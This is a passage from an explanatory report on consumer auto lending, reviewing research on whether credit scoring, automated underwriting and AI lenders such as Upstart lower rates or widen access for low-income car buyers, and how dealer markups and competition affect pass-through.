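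People who had never been bankrupt paid for this through slightly higher rates, which cost them about $2.90 each over five years. The welfare loss was about $598,000 a year, or three cents for every dollar that went to people who had been bankrupt.

Those figures are from a 2022 draft. The 2025 version in the Journal of Financial Economics instead describes the result as the effect of letting lenders see bankruptcy flags forever. Previously bankrupt borrowers would lose a lot, and efficiency would rise only modestly.

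Jansen and colleagues assume in their main model that competition forces lenders to charge exactly what a loan costs them. They show that markups would not change the result as long as lenders add the same amount for both groups and the two groups are equally sensitive to price. Because few people take out a car loan in any given month, they predicted interest rates from people's scores, but the rates on actual loans gave similar results. They found little sign of adverse selection, since changes in the interest rate had no clear effect on how many borrowers defaulted.

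Two other features of the test limit what we can learn from it about better prediction for poor borrowers. It leaves out anyone whom every lender refuses, so it misses the benefit to a safe applicant who gets approved for the first time. The price change was also tiny. A borrower whom a better model moved from subprime to near prime would save about five percentage points, more than 20 times the effect of removing a flag. Jansen and colleagues calculate that the loss would stay below 21 cents per dollar redistributed for price changes up to eight times as large as theirs. For larger changes the share would presumably keep growing, so better prediction could produce a fair amount of overall benefit as well as redistributing money.

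The calculation values a dollar equally for everyone. Someone who gives more weight to poor households might object to a transfer from risky borrowers to safe ones if the risky borrowers were poorer. Among low-income car buyers, the people who would pay more could easily be those with the least money to spare.

### Similar borrowers already pay different rates

If rates matched costs, two people with the same chance of default would pay about the same rate. *Subprime Auto Loan Outcomes by Lender Type* (Clarkberg, Gardner and Low, 2021), written for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, tested this on loans made between 2014 and 2016 to people with credit scores of 620 or less. It drew the loans from a one-in-48 sample of American credit records and followed each for about three years.

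Banks charged these borrowers about 10% on average, while finance companies and buy-here-pay-here dealers charged between 15% and 20%. Default rates differed in the same direction. About 15% of bank borrowers fell at least 60 days behind, compared with between 25% and 40% at finance companies and buy-here-pay-here dealers. The extremes are close to the two groups in the example above, since a 5% annual risk adds up to 14% over three years and a 15% annual risk to 39%. (The match is loose, because many borrowers who fall 60 days behind catch up again.)

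Default explained only part of the gap in interest rates. Clarkberg and colleagues looked at borrowers with credit scores of at least 560, a range that includes the care worker, and adjusted for score, age, whether the borrower had a mortgage and whether someone else had also signed the loan. After these adjustments, customers of small buy-here-pay-here dealers were no more likely to default than bank customers, but they paid about 13% interest, compared with 9% at a bank. The difference was $894 on a typical loan from one of these dealers. In a similar comparison, small finance companies charged 18% and large ones 13%, a difference of $1,348.

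Small dealers may charge higher rates than banks for several reasons. They may lose more on each default, perhaps because their cars are worth less at auction, in which case they should charge risky customers a lot more than safe ones. They may be unable to tell which customers are safe, or see no reason to give them a discount, in which case all their customers should pay about the same rate. Banks may also be able to borrow at lower rates, which would lower the rate for all of their customers equally.

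Clarkberg and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the interest rates paid by borrowers who later fell 90 days behind with those paid by borrowers who did not. At banks, those who fell behind had been paying about 11% and the others about 9%, even after the same adjustments. Banks had apparently spotted risks that do not show up in the credit records. The difference was smaller at small finance companies and buy-here-pay-here dealers. This counts against the idea that defaults cost those lenders more, and fits the explanation that they charge customers similar rates regardless of risk or have higher costs on all their loans. The small dealers were also quicker than banks to repossess a car from a borrower who was seriously behind, which does not suggest that they found repossession especially expensive.

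If pooling is the reason for high rates, some safe customers of the most expensive lenders could pay less. Roughly 30% of the customers of small buy-here-pay-here dealers had a predicted risk under 20%, while about 20% of bank customers had a predicted risk above 20%. But some of the low-risk dealer customers might be able to get a lower rate by applying to a bank, even without a better model.

The comparison has limitations. Small dealers report few of their loans to the credit bureaus, and the loans they do report tend to go to people with better credit scores. The credit records also omit down payments, fees and the value of the car, so two borrowers who look identical in the records may not be. A dealer that lends its own money can also charge less interest and more for the car, so the interest rate may not reflect the full price of borrowing. The loans are also about ten years old, so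 their rates are out of date.

### Risk falls as the loan ages, but the rate stays the same

A lender sets the rate on the day the buyer signs, when it knows least about her. Each payment after that gives the lender more information. *On the Convergence of Credit Risk in Current Consumer Automobile Loans* measures how quickly this information builds up. For each month of a loan's life, it estimates what share of the loans still being paid default in that month.

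At first, subprime loans default far more often than prime loans. Their default rate then falls while that of prime loans stays roughly level, until the two rates are statistically indistinguishable. The table shows the month when this happened for loans with six-year terms.

| Group at signing | Matches prime: 2017 bonds | Matches super prime: 2017 bonds | Matches prime: 2019 bonds | Matches super prime: 2019 bonds |
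|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep subprime | Month 50 | Month 52 | Month 58 | Month 58 |
| Subprime | Month 42 | Month 48 | Month 25 | Month 42 |
| Near prime | Month 13 | Month 34 | Month 15 | Month 15 |

"Matches" is slightly too strong a word, because the test counts two groups as having converged once the margins of error around their default rates overlap for two months in a row. Those margins widen as borrowers default or pay off their loans early and fewer remain, so they would eventually overlap even if a small difference in risk persisted.

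The pandemic also played a part, because a burst of subprime defaults in spring 2020 would have removed many of the weakest borrowers at once. The burst came around month 40 for the 2017 bonds, just before their subprime loans converged with prime ones. But it came around month 10 for the 2019 bonds, and their subprime loans took another 15 months to converge, so the age of the loans seems to matter as well as the shock.

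A likely explanation for the fall in risk is that the riskiest borrowers default early and leave the safer ones behind. Suppose 100 people get the same credit score, but 70 have a 3% chance of default each year and the other 30 have a 40% chance. In the first year, 14 default. After three years, only six or seven of the risky borrowers are left, and the default rate among everyone still paying has dropped to about 6%, even though nobody's own risk has changed. Some people's risk probably changes too, for instance because they find steadier work, but the loan records don't show how much each effect contributes. Rising equity does not explain the fall, because cars lose value so quickly that most of these borrowers probably still owed more than the car was worth when their risk converged.

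With the costs assumed earlier, the break-even rate for this group is 19.2% in the first year, almost exactly what the care worker pays, and 12.7% by the fourth. A lender whose model could identify the 70 safe borrowers at signing could offer them 10.1% from the start. The other 30 would have to pay 53%, so in practice they would get no loan.

Borrowers who have kept up their payments can try to refinance by taking out a new loan at a lower rate to pay off the old one. In the 2017 bonds, the average subprime borrower who was still paying at month 42 owed $10,835 at 17.93%. Refinancing at the average prime rate would have saved $54 a month and $1,616 in total, if the new lender charged no fee. Near-prime borrowers could have saved more, about $2,200, because they converged with prime so much earlier. Most borrowers in both groups waited longer than they should have. Some may not have known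 they could refinance, and others may have found no lender willing to take over a loan larger than the car's value.

If everyone who could refinance did so, though, new borrowers would pay more. On high-rate loans, lenders make much of their profit late, from borrowers who are still paying, and this profit helps cover losses from early defaults. If those borrowers refinance elsewhere at month 42, the lender has to recover the losses sooner by charging a higher starting rate. Refinancing would therefore move money from new borrowers to those with a proven record, much as a better model moves it from risky borrowers to safe ones.

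A lender could instead write the reduction into the contract, so that the rate falls after two or three years of on-time payments. The starting rate would have to be higher than today's fixed rate, which is a problem for a buyer who can barely afford the first payment. But the lender would not have to predict who will repay.

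## What happened when auto lenders adopted better prediction?

Researchers have followed several auto lenders as they adopted better formulas or data. In the three best-documented cases, the lenders' profits rose and interest rates did not fall. Some borrowers still benefited by getting a newer car or a loan that lenders would once have refused, but some riskier applicants lost the chance to buy a car.

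### A used-car company starts checking credit

In June 2001, a used-car company that lent customers the money to buy its cars started using credit scores. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013), in *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, found that the company's profit rose by roughly $1,000 a loan, on loans averaging about $9,000. Their 2009 draft, *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, gives detailed figures on the customers.

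These customers were poor even by the standards of subprime lending. The average applicant had a household income of about $28,000, almost a third had no bank account, and most had credit scores below 600. Interest rates averaged close to 30%. About 35% of loans defaulted within a year, and fewer than 40% of borrowers repaid in full.

Before the change, the company did not look at credit reports. Staff at each dealership asked about income, family and debts, and every buyer had to put down at least $600. Afterward, the company pulled each applicant's credit report and scored it with its own formula. The formula had to separate people in temporary money trouble from people who were always short of money, whereas general credit scores cover everyone from the safest borrowers to the riskiest. The formula worked fairly well. In the first year, 50% of the borrowers it rated in the safest third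 repaid in full, compared with 31% in the riskiest third.

The company used the score to set the minimum down payment, which rose to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest applicants, and to decide how expensive a car each applicant could finance. It did not use the score to set interest rates, because it already charged nearly everyone about the maximum that state law allowed.

To measure the effect, Einav and colleagues compared applicants from 2000 with applicants from the year after the change. The company had no credit histories for the earlier group, so the researchers sorted both groups into high, medium and low risk by income and existing debts.

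Almost one in four high-risk applicants bought a car in 2000. That share fell by more than half after lenders adopted scoring, probably because few of them could afford the larger down payment. Among those who still bought, the default rate fell from 70% to 62%. Out of every 100 high-risk applicants, about 24 used to buy a car and about 17 of them defaulted. With scoring, about 11 bought and 7 defaulted. Scoring kept about ten future defaulters from buying, along with about three people who would have repaid.

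Low-risk applicants bought cars as often as before, at about the same interest rates, but the company let them borrow more. The cars they chose cost the company $431 more on average, and the company charged them $1,125 more. They got better cars, but most of the extra price was markup. The company made an extra $1,059 on each of these sales, about as much as it gained on each sale to a high-risk applicant.

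The study compared two periods and was not an experiment. The economy slowed in 2001, and the company had 12% fewer applicants in the second period. But a slowdown should raise defaults, and adjusting for local unemployment and house prices made the estimated gain slightly larger. A slowdown is also unlikely to have halved purchases in one group while leaving them unchanged in another.

Before scoring, some of the company's dealerships made far more money than others, mainly because fewer of their customers defaulted. The 2013 paper finds that scoring narrowed the gap, although the draft had found little sign of this. One explanation is that the formula helped weaker managers judge borrowers' risk, which only the better managers had been doing well.

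### An equation competes with human underwriters

A large indirect lender later ran its old and new methods side by side. From 2013, it assigned each application at random either to a human underwriter or to an automated system. About 2 million applications from more than 4,000 dealerships produced roughly 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the automated loans were 10.2% more profitable and 6.8% less likely to default. (Jansen also worked on the study of bankruptcy flags, with a different team.)

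The changes were modest in absolute terms. About 23% of the loans defaulted or were likely to, and automation lowered that by 1.6 percentage points. Profit rose by 2.7 percentage points, from 26.4%. Profit here means the discounted value of everything the lender collects, minus what it paid for the loan, as a share of what it paid.

Borrowers paid slightly higher interest rates under automation. The average rate was 18.9%, and automated loans were 0.44 percentage points above those handled by people, according to the online appendix to the paper by Jansen and colleagues. Among loans with similar borrowers, cars and terms, the difference was 0.29 points. That would add $2 to $4 a month to the care worker's loan. The break-even formula implies that a fall in defaults of this size should have let the lender cut its rate by a few tenths of a percentage point, but the lender raised it by about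 that much.

The lender does not seem to have lost much business by charging higher rates, since the automated system produced 49% of the loans. The system may have approved more applicants, which would have offset losing more bids, or dealers may not have chosen the bid with the lowest rate for the buyer.

The automated system was an ordinary regression equation, much like the scorecards lenders have used for decades. Human underwriters had worked from a guideline sheet that sorted borrowers into tiers and set a price for each tier, so the riskiest borrower in a tier paid the same rate as the safest. The equation could estimate each applicant's risk separately, but it used much the same information as the guidelines.

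The underwriters also had reasons to bid low. Indarte (2021), a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, reports that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. The lender required a special exception and a higher rate for loans to risky borrowers above 125% of the car's value. Jansen and colleagues found that loans approved by people clustered just below that limit, often at lower rates and to riskier borrowers. In that narrow range, automated loans were about eight percentage points less likely to default within three years than loans approved by people.

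It is hard to say how much of the profit came from better prediction, because underwriters may have been giving discounts to win business. If they were, automation would have raised profits just by ending the discounts, and the borrowers who used to get them would have lost out. Underwriters also did worse on loans whose outcomes were hard to predict, perhaps because they struggled with complicated cases. But Indarte points out that complicated loans may also be easier to manipulate.

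The advantage was largest for the borrowers lenders find hardest to judge. Automation raised profit by 5.3 points among applicants in the bottom third for credit score and the top third for debt relative to income, compared with 2.6 points among those who looked safest on both measures. The gain was about as large on loans without a dealer markup, so dealers' own pricing does not explain it. It was also about the same whatever the racial makeup of the area around the dealership, although we can infer little from that about how individual applicants fared.

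The study has no comparable records of the people each method refused, so it cannot show whether the equation approved more low-income applicants or just different ones. It also covers only one lender. Indarte asks whether competition would erode the extra profit once many lenders used such systems. If it did, some of the gain could reach borrowers as lower rates.

### Automated lending after COVID-19 struck

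Automated underwriting relies on borrowers behaving as similar borrowers did in the past. In spring 2020, many people suddenly lost their jobs, while government payments and pauses on debt repayment kept credit scores higher than they would otherwise have been. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines whether human underwriters performed better than automated systems in these conditions.

Lenders that sell auto-loan bonds to the public have to report on every loan, including whether a person or a computer approved it. These reports show that between 2018 and 2022, Capital One and Ford Credit automated nearly all their approvals, while people still decided more than half of the loans at Nissan's finance arm.

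Lenders let the computer approve the easy cases and pass many of the doubtful ones to staff, so comparing all automated loans with all those decided by staff would be misleading. Khoei therefore used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. At Nissan, the chance of an automated decision jumps by 16 percentage points at a credit score of 720. At Volkswagen's finance arm, it jumps by 20 percentage points at 660 and 24 at 700. Someone with a score of 721 is much like someone with 719, so if borrowers just above the cut-off default more often, automation is a likely cause.

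Most loans near the line get the same kind of decision on either side of it. The gap in defaults therefore has to be scaled up to find the effect on the loans that switch:

effect of automation = jump in default rate ÷ jump in share of loans automated

If crossing the line raised the default rate by 0.1 percentage points and the share of loans that were automated by 10 points, automation would have raised the default rate by 1 percentage point among the loans that switched.

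Before the pandemic, automated and human approval performed equally well at these cut-offs. That fits the experiment, in which automation made little difference for safer borrowers. But Khoei estimates that after the pandemic began, automatically approved loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year than comparable loans approved by people, and 14.3 points more likely to default within three years.

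The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Only 2.7% of loans in the comparison defaulted within three years, so an effect of 14.3 points would mean that the loans that switched were far riskier than average. In the combined data, the automated share rose by only about 8.5 points at the cut-offs, so the method multiplies any gap in defaults, and any error in that gap, by about 12.

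Some of the extra defaults may also have happened because automated lenders let people take on more debt, rather than because they misjudged who was risky. After the pandemic began, automated loans became larger and longer than comparable loans approved by people. Khoei attributes this to human underwriters growing cautious while the automated rules stayed the same. The underwriters may have discounted the inflated credit scores or expected layoffs in industries such as travel, though the data do not record their reasoning.

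The borrowers near these cut-offs were also very different from the care worker. They were buying new cars and, on average, had an interest rate of 3.3%, a credit score of 722 and an income of about $84,000.

To learn about riskier borrowers, Khoei compared lenders that automated everything with lenders that used both methods. After the pandemic began, the one-year default rate rose by 1.2 percentage points more at the fully automated lenders than at the others, and the three-year rate by 2.6 points more. Their interest rates also rose by about 0.4 points more. Most of the extra defaults came from borrowers with lower credit scores, lower incomes and loans that were large relative to the car's value. Interest rates also rose most for these borrowers.

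This comparison covers more people but is weaker evidence about causes, because Capital One and Ford Credit differ from the finance arms of Toyota and BMW in many ways besides how they approve loans. It also covers only new cars, and the average borrower had a credit score of 747, so many of the "lower" scores are still quite good.

The problem seems to have been temporary. At Nissan and Volkswagen, the gap between automated and human decisions narrowed over the following three years, probably because the lenders updated their models with newer data. Until those data arrive, an automated lender may keep approving loans that low-income buyers can no longer afford, and raise rates for similar buyers.

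### Proof of a job

Some lenders got better results from checking information that applicants had already given them. A lender can check the care worker's stated employer and income by phoning the employer, which takes time, or by searching a database run by the credit bureau Equifax. The lender instantly sees her job title, income and time in the job if her employer takes part, and otherwise finds nothing. Employers join for free, mainly to avoid answering such inquiries themselves, and Equifax charges the lender for each successful search.

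In *The Value of Verified Employment Data for Consumer Lending* (2021), Chan, Hamdi and colleagues studied 495 employers that joined during 2016 and 2017. They compared auto loan applicants from each employer before and after it joined, using applicants from the other employers to account for general trends. The applicants had an average credit score of 569. All of the roughly 176,000 inquiries concerned people who had a job at the time, so only the lender's ability to confirm the job changed.

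The share of applicants who got an auto loan rose from 35.5% to 48.1%, a relative increase that is coincidentally also 35.5%. The table shows the results by credit tier, with some starting shares calculated from the reported increases.

| Credit score | Got a loan before employer joined | Got a loan after employer joined | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 | 12% | 30% | +0.39 points |
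| 500–600 | 31% | 45% | +0.43 points |
| 600–660 | 58% | 66% | +0.46 points |
| 660–720 | 66% | 70% | +0.27 points |

This is the clearest evidence that better information can help low-score applicants get auto loans. Approvals rose soon after an employer joined and then stayed near the new level, with no similar rise in the months before. Applicants' average credit score and income did not change. A new policy at a few large lenders, or a shift in who applied, probably would not produce this pattern across hundreds of employers that joined at different times.

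The study counts a loan if it appears on the applicant's credit record, whichever lender made it, so someone who switched between lenders that report their loans would not count as a gain. But the gain would include people who would otherwise have borrowed from a buy-here-pay-here dealer that does not report its loans, or found a loan a few months later. The number of additional people who got a car is therefore probably smaller than the number of additional loans.

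Average interest rates rose by 0.42 percentage points, from 13.4%. About a quarter of the loans made after an employer joined went to people who would not otherwise have got one. If those people paid about 1.6 points more than everyone else, the average would rise by this much even if nobody paid more than before. There is no sign that people who would have been approved anyway got a discount for having a confirmed job.

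The new borrowers had more trouble repaying. By April 2020, the average loan made after an employer joined had $273 more in overdue payments. If the additional borrowers account for all of that increase, each was about $1,000 further behind than other borrowers with similar credit scores. A lender can confirm that applicants have a job on the day they apply, but they may lose it within the next two years.

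Lenders' profit still rose by the study's measure, by $226 per application, or 19.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from applicants with scores below 600. The increase was about $1,800 for each additional loan over roughly three years. This measure subtracts overdue payments from interest but leaves out Equifax's fee and the lender's cost of borrowing the money. Because the loans averaged $21,000, the cost of borrowing could offset much of that $1,800.

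One of the four researchers worked for Equifax, which sells the service and supplied the data. Most of the employers had at least 1,000 workers, although the effect was almost the same at smaller ones. The database helps people who work for themselves or for cash much less. The care worker would benefit if she worked for a large agency, but probably not if several families paid her directly.

### Upstart

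Upstart is a California company whose software approves loans using education and job history as well as credit records. It advertises that lenders using its AI "can approve more borrowers at lower rates." The best evidence for this claim comes from personal loans, which, unlike auto loans, are not secured by a car.

*Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) compared Upstart's decisions with those of a more traditional model that Upstart had developed with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for reporting to the regulator. The traditional model would have rejected 60% of the borrowers with credit scores below 640 who got loans through Upstart. It would also have charged significantly higher rates to the low-score borrowers it accepted. Loans to people with low scores earned about as much as other loans, so Upstart does not seem to have been lending at a loss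 in order to grow.

Di Maggio and colleagues added the extra data to the traditional model to test whether the gain came from the data or from a better algorithm. With the extra data, the traditional model approved many more people with low scores and charged lower rates, so the data mattered a good deal. This differs from the finding that bank-account data adds little to a full credit report, perhaps because a degree or a new job can predict future income better than past transactions do.

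The people who benefited most had short credit histories, advanced degrees and salaried jobs. A lender that looks at education can pick out a recent graduate with a short credit history. The care worker's score is low because she has missed payments, and she may have no degree, so data on education could help her little or even count against her.

Among the loans Upstart made, people with credit scores of 620 defaulted about as often as people with scores of 690. Upstart would have approved people with very low scores only when something else about them looked good, so this doesn't prove that credit scores fail to predict default below 700.

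The comparison also has two weaknesses. One of the three researchers worked at Upstart, and the rejected borrowers are people a model would have rejected, not people lenders actually turned down, so some of them might have found a similar loan elsewhere.

Upstart made 20,023 auto loans worth $426 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from 5,058 loans a year earlier (Moore, *Upstart's Q2 auto loan originations surge 264% YoY*). That was about 0.2% of all new auto lending in the quarter. Over the same period, Upstart stopped refinancing auto loans.

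These figures don't show whether Upstart's car buyers pay less than they would elsewhere, or how many of them default. Auto Finance News reported in August 2026 that the company had not yet set up a program to sell auto-loan bonds but expected to. If Upstart sells these bonds to the public, it will have to publish the same kind of loan-by-loan records that Khoei used, and outsiders could begin to check both. They could also test Upstart's claim, made in its report on third-quarter 2025 results, that its system adjusts precisely and quickly when the economy changes.

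### Tricolor

Tricolor, a Texas company that went bankrupt in 2025, sold used cars and lent buyers the money, mainly to Hispanic customers. Many had no credit score. Tricolor advertised that its AI could find the reliable borrowers among them, and that it could offer those borrowers lower rates than they would get elsewhere. If that had been true, the company would have been close to a working example of better prediction helping low-income buyers.

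In August 2026, after Tricolor's collapse, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the company's former chief executive, Daniel Chu, and two other former executives with fraud. The SEC alleges that Tricolor promised the same loans as security to more than one creditor, and that bond investors were still owed about $945 million, according to Pape (2026) in *SEC sues three ex-Tricolor executives over bond fraud*. It also alleges that the executives filled bond pools with dead loans and hid an $800 million gap between the loans Tricolor had promised its creditors and the loans it had, according to Romero (2026) in *SEC accuses Tricolor executives of hiding $800 million collateral hole*.

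In the criminal case, Tricolor's former chief operating officer pleaded guilty to fraud charges in June 2026 (Law360, *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*). Chu, the company's founder, is contesting the charges. In August a federal judge refused to dismiss the lead count against him, which accuses him of running a criminal enterprise (Law360, *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count*). In September he asked the court to exclude evidence from searches of his communications (Law360, *Ex-Tricolor CEO Says Feds Botched Warrants In Fraud Case*).

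These charges are not evidence that Tricolor's model failed, because a company can pledge the same loan twice however well it predicts repayment. The $800 million might be missing because customers defaulted more often than the model predicted, which would count against the model. High running costs or expanding too fast could also explain the gap.

Tricolor's success before the collapse does not show that the model worked, either. If the company was borrowing several times against the same loans, it could have kept lending at rates that did not cover its costs. If it was passing off bad loans as good ones, its reported default rates would have been lower than the actual ones. Judging the model would require each customer's original score and true payment history.

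## Do savings from better prediction reach the borrower?

In the best-documented cases, lenders that adopted better prediction earned more from it without cutting their rates. Suppose a new model lets a lender profitably fund the care worker's loan at 17.1% instead of 19.1%. She would save about $16 a month if she got the full reduction. But the lender may leave its bid unchanged and keep the difference. If it does lower its bid, the dealer may add a bigger markup or charge more for the car. Economists call the share of the saving that reaches her the pass-through.

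### Whether the lender lowers its bid

A lender with a better model only has to bid low enough to win the loan. If its closest rival cannot go below 19%, the lender can bid 18.9% and keep almost all of the saving. Once a second lender has an equally good model, each has a reason to undercut the other, and bids should fall toward 17.1%.

Borrowers can also refuse an expensive loan, which limits even a lender with no rivals. Suppose the share of applicants who accept falls steadily as the rate rises, until nobody accepts. The lender then earns the most by charging

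rate = (break-even rate + rate at which nobody accepts) ÷ 2

If nobody accepts a rate of 23%, a lender that breaks even at 17% will charge 20%. If its break-even rate falls to 15%, it will charge 19%. In this simple case, the lender passes half of the saving on to the borrower.

The same formula shows how better data could raise someone's rate. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally likely to repay, so the lender breaks even at 17% on both. One group has other offers, and nobody in it would pay more than 19%. The other has few alternatives, and some of its members would pay nearly 25%. A lender that can tell the groups apart will charge the first 18% and the second 21%. Much of the data that helps predict default, such as a string of recent credit applications, may also help predict who will accept a high rate.

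*The impact of discriminatory pricing based on customer risk* (Amaral, Kolsarici and Nediak, 2023) estimated how much a Canadian car lender could gain by setting rates with an algorithm instead of letting dealership salespeople choose them. The researchers used the lender's records to estimate how customers in different risk groups responded to price, then calculated the most profitable rate for each group. The lender's profit could have been 34% higher, according to *AI has the power to revolutionize lending* (Amaral, 2024).

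The salespeople had charged the riskiest customers about 0.5 percentage points more than the safest. The algorithm would have charged them 1.07 points more, while slightly cutting rates for everyone else. That 1.07-point difference would come to about £10 a month on a three-year loan of £20,000. The algorithm would have charged these customers more partly because they have fewer options and are less likely to turn down an expensive loan, not only because they are riskier.

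The lender's approval rate was over 50 percentage points higher for low-risk applicants than for high-risk ones. Amaral thinks the lender would very probably approve more high-risk applicants if it used the algorithm, because it would earn more from them. But the study only simulated new prices, so it did not measure any change in approvals.

Salespeople already use their judgment about who will pay more. *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* examined another indirect auto lender, whose sales force could adjust the official prices. The adjustments raised the lender's profit by about 11%, and setting prices centrally from data could have raised it by up to a further 20%. Some of the profit that lenders make from better models may therefore come from charging less price-sensitive customers more, rather than from avoiding defaults.

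### More lenders can mean higher subprime rates

Competition should push lenders to pass on their savings, but it can also discourage them from investing in a better model. Yannelis and Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets*, start from the fact that a prediction model costs a lot to build but very little to use on each additional applicant, so it is worth more to a lender with many customers.

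In their theoretical model, some borrowers always repay and others always default. Each lender chooses how much to spend on screening out defaulters and what rate to charge. The rate has to cover losses on the defaulters the lender fails to screen out, plus a profit margin that shrinks as more lenders compete.

Suppose a subprime market has 1,000 borrowers who will repay and 200 who will default, and each default costs a lender $6,000. A screening system costs each lender $150,000 and catches half of its defaulters. The system would save each lender $300,000 if two lenders split the market equally, but only $100,000 if six did, so lenders would buy it only in the two-lender market. With six lenders, each borrower who repays has to cover $1,200 of other people's defaults. With two, each has to cover $900, made up of $600 for defaults and $300 for the two screening systems. The two lenders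 could therefore make up to $300 more profit per repaid loan than the six before borrowers who repay were worse off.

Among prime borrowers, there may be only ten defaulters for every 1,000 people who repay. No lender would gain enough from screening them to justify spending $150,000 on it, so adding lenders only reduces the profit margin. The theory therefore predicts that more competition will lower rates for prime borrowers but may raise them for subprime ones.

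Yannelis and Zhang tested this on a sample of TransUnion credit records, comparing auto loans across counties and years. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of lenders' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal lenders. A large rise in concentration (two standard deviations) was associated with interest rates about one percentage point higher for borrowers with credit scores above 600 and about one point lower for those with scores below 600.

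Other patterns fit the theory. Fewer borrowers fell behind in concentrated markets, and lenders there were more likely to buy CreditVision, a TransUnion product that adds data beyond the credit score. Subprime borrowers in those markets took out fewer loans, even though rates were lower. Lower rates would normally attract more borrowers, so lenders were probably turning more people away.

The lower average rate doesn't necessarily mean that any borrower pays less, because the average can fall when the riskiest applicants no longer get loans. The results are also correlations, although they hold up when the researchers compare each county with itself over time. Local concentration may matter less for loans that dealers arrange, because a dealer can send an application to lenders anywhere in the country. A national lender can spread the cost of a model over all its markets, and the pattern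 was weaker, though still present, among large lenders.

Chicago Booth Review's *When It Comes to Subprime Car Loans, Competition Drives Rates Up* (2022) reports that researchers advise antitrust regulators to consider allowing some concentration in subprime lending. But in their account, competition raises rates because screening has a high fixed cost. If small lenders could buy good predictions for a few dollars per applicant, they would have the same reason to screen as large ones, and competition could push rates down as usual.

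### What the dealer adds

When a lender lowers its bid, the dealer sees it first. For a typical prime borrower, the dealer then adds a markup, and the lender pays the dealer its share of the markup upfront, a payment known as the dealer reserve. Grunewald, Lanning and colleagues (2023), in *Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation*, studied several million loans from 2010 to 2014, focusing on borrowers with credit scores above 720. Their records, unusually, show both the lender's bid and the markup.

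Dealers marked up 78.5% of these loans. The average markup was 1.13 percentage points, and most lenders did not allow more than 2 to 2.5. The median markup cost the borrower $647 over the life of the loan, and a tenth of borrowers paid at least $1,655. The dealer's reserve was roughly

reserve = $100 + 0.71 × extra interest from the markup

A markup that costs the borrower $1,000 therefore earns the dealer about $810.

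The usual data on the borrower, loan, car, lender and month explained 38% of the variation in lenders' bids but only 7% of the variation in dealers' markups. Dealers seem to base markups on what they learn about buyers during the hours buyers spend in the showroom.

Dealers mark up interest rates even though they keep only about 71 cents of an extra dollar in interest, compared with nearly all of an extra dollar on the price of the car. If buyers disliked both equally, dealers would put the whole increase on the car. In a November 2020 draft, Grunewald and colleagues used this to estimate how much less buyers care about interest. On average, buyers acted as if they would pay a dollar more in finance charges to get 86 cents off the price of the car. The tenth of buyers least sensitive to finance charges would do so for 77 cents or less, while the most sensitive treated the two costs as about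 equal.

The 2023 version explains markups differently, by what buyers think they could get elsewhere. Leaving out the fixed part of the reserve, the result of the bargaining is

buyer's rate = w × rate she expects elsewhere + (1 − w) × lender's bid

where w is the dealer's bargaining strength, from 0 to 1. Suppose a buyer expects to pay 20% elsewhere, the lender bids 18%, and w is one half. She pays 19%. If a better model lowers the bid to 16%, she pays 18%, and the dealer's markup rises from one point to two. She gets half of the saving. If other lenders also cut their rates by two points, so that she expects 18% elsewhere, she pays 17% and gets all of it.

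To benefit, a borrower has to know that other lenders have become cheaper, and many buyers do not compare lenders. In a survey that Grunewald and colleagues linked to credit records, 43% of respondents thought that all lenders charge about the same for the same type of loan. They paid rates about 0.47 percentage points higher than similar borrowers who did not think so. The 21% who thought that dealers offer the best rate a buyer qualifies for paid about 0.35 percentage points more than similar borrowers without that belief.

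Telling buyers about better offers might help less than expected. In one simulation, finance charges fell, but dealers raised car prices by an average of $306, so the total cost of the car and loan fell by only $56.

### Would banning markups help?

Britain's financial regulator banned discretionary markups in 2021. Grunewald and colleagues simulated a similar ban in the United States and found two opposing effects. Lenders would raise their own rates because they would lose their share of the markup, while dealers would lower car prices because bigger loans would no longer earn them more from markups.

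The average buyer would pay $147 less in total, and buyers as a group would gain about $670 million a year. Buyers who expected poor offers elsewhere would gain the most, and they tended to have lower incomes and less education. Buyers who expected good offers would lose on average.

The estimate depends heavily on how the researchers model the market. In an April 2020 draft, they estimated that a ban would make buyers worse off, but in the November 2020 draft they estimated gains several times as large as those in the 2023 version.

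Momeni (2024), in *Competition and Shrouded Attributes in Auto Loan Markets*, doubts that a ban would help. Most states have laws that keep new dealerships a certain distance from existing ones that sell the same brand. Momeni combined these distances with the amount of buildable land in each area to isolate differences in the number of new-car dealers. Where the number of dealers was one standard deviation higher, car prices were $264 lower but loan markups were 0.38 points higher, and monthly payments did not change.

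Momeni's explanation is that many buyers aim for a round monthly payment, such as $300. When competition lowers the price of the car, the dealer can raise the interest rate until the payment returns to $300. If dealers could not add a markup, they might compete less on car prices. This also suggests that a buyer who looks only at the payment may not notice when a better model lowers the lender's bid.

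In the mid-2010s, three American banks stopped letting dealers add a markup and paid them a flat 3% of the loan instead. *Designing Dealer Compensation in the Auto-Loan Market* (Jiang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) compared about 181,000 loans from these banks and five similar competitors, from ten weeks before the change to ten weeks after.

| Credit score | Change in rate at the three banks | Change in their market share |
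|---|---|---|
| 600–650 | −0.22 points | −1.3 points |
| 651–700 | −0.28 points | −1.7 points |
| 701–750 | −0.16 points | −1.7 points |
| 751–800 | No clear change | No clear change |
| 801–850 | +0.08 points | +1.4 points |

The banks lost business where their loans became cheaper and gained it where they became more expensive, probably because dealers sent borrowers with lower scores to lenders that still allowed a markup. The study covers only 20 weeks and few subprime borrowers, but it shows why a lender may struggle to pass on a saving. The dealer may keep part of any reduction in the lender's bid, and may take the loan elsewhere if the lender lowers the buyer's rate by paying the dealer less.

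The banks might have done better by paying dealers the same dollar amount for every loan instead of the 3% fee. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, this flat payment made the banks' market share 4.4% larger and left buyers better off.

### Subprime dealers often lose money on the loan

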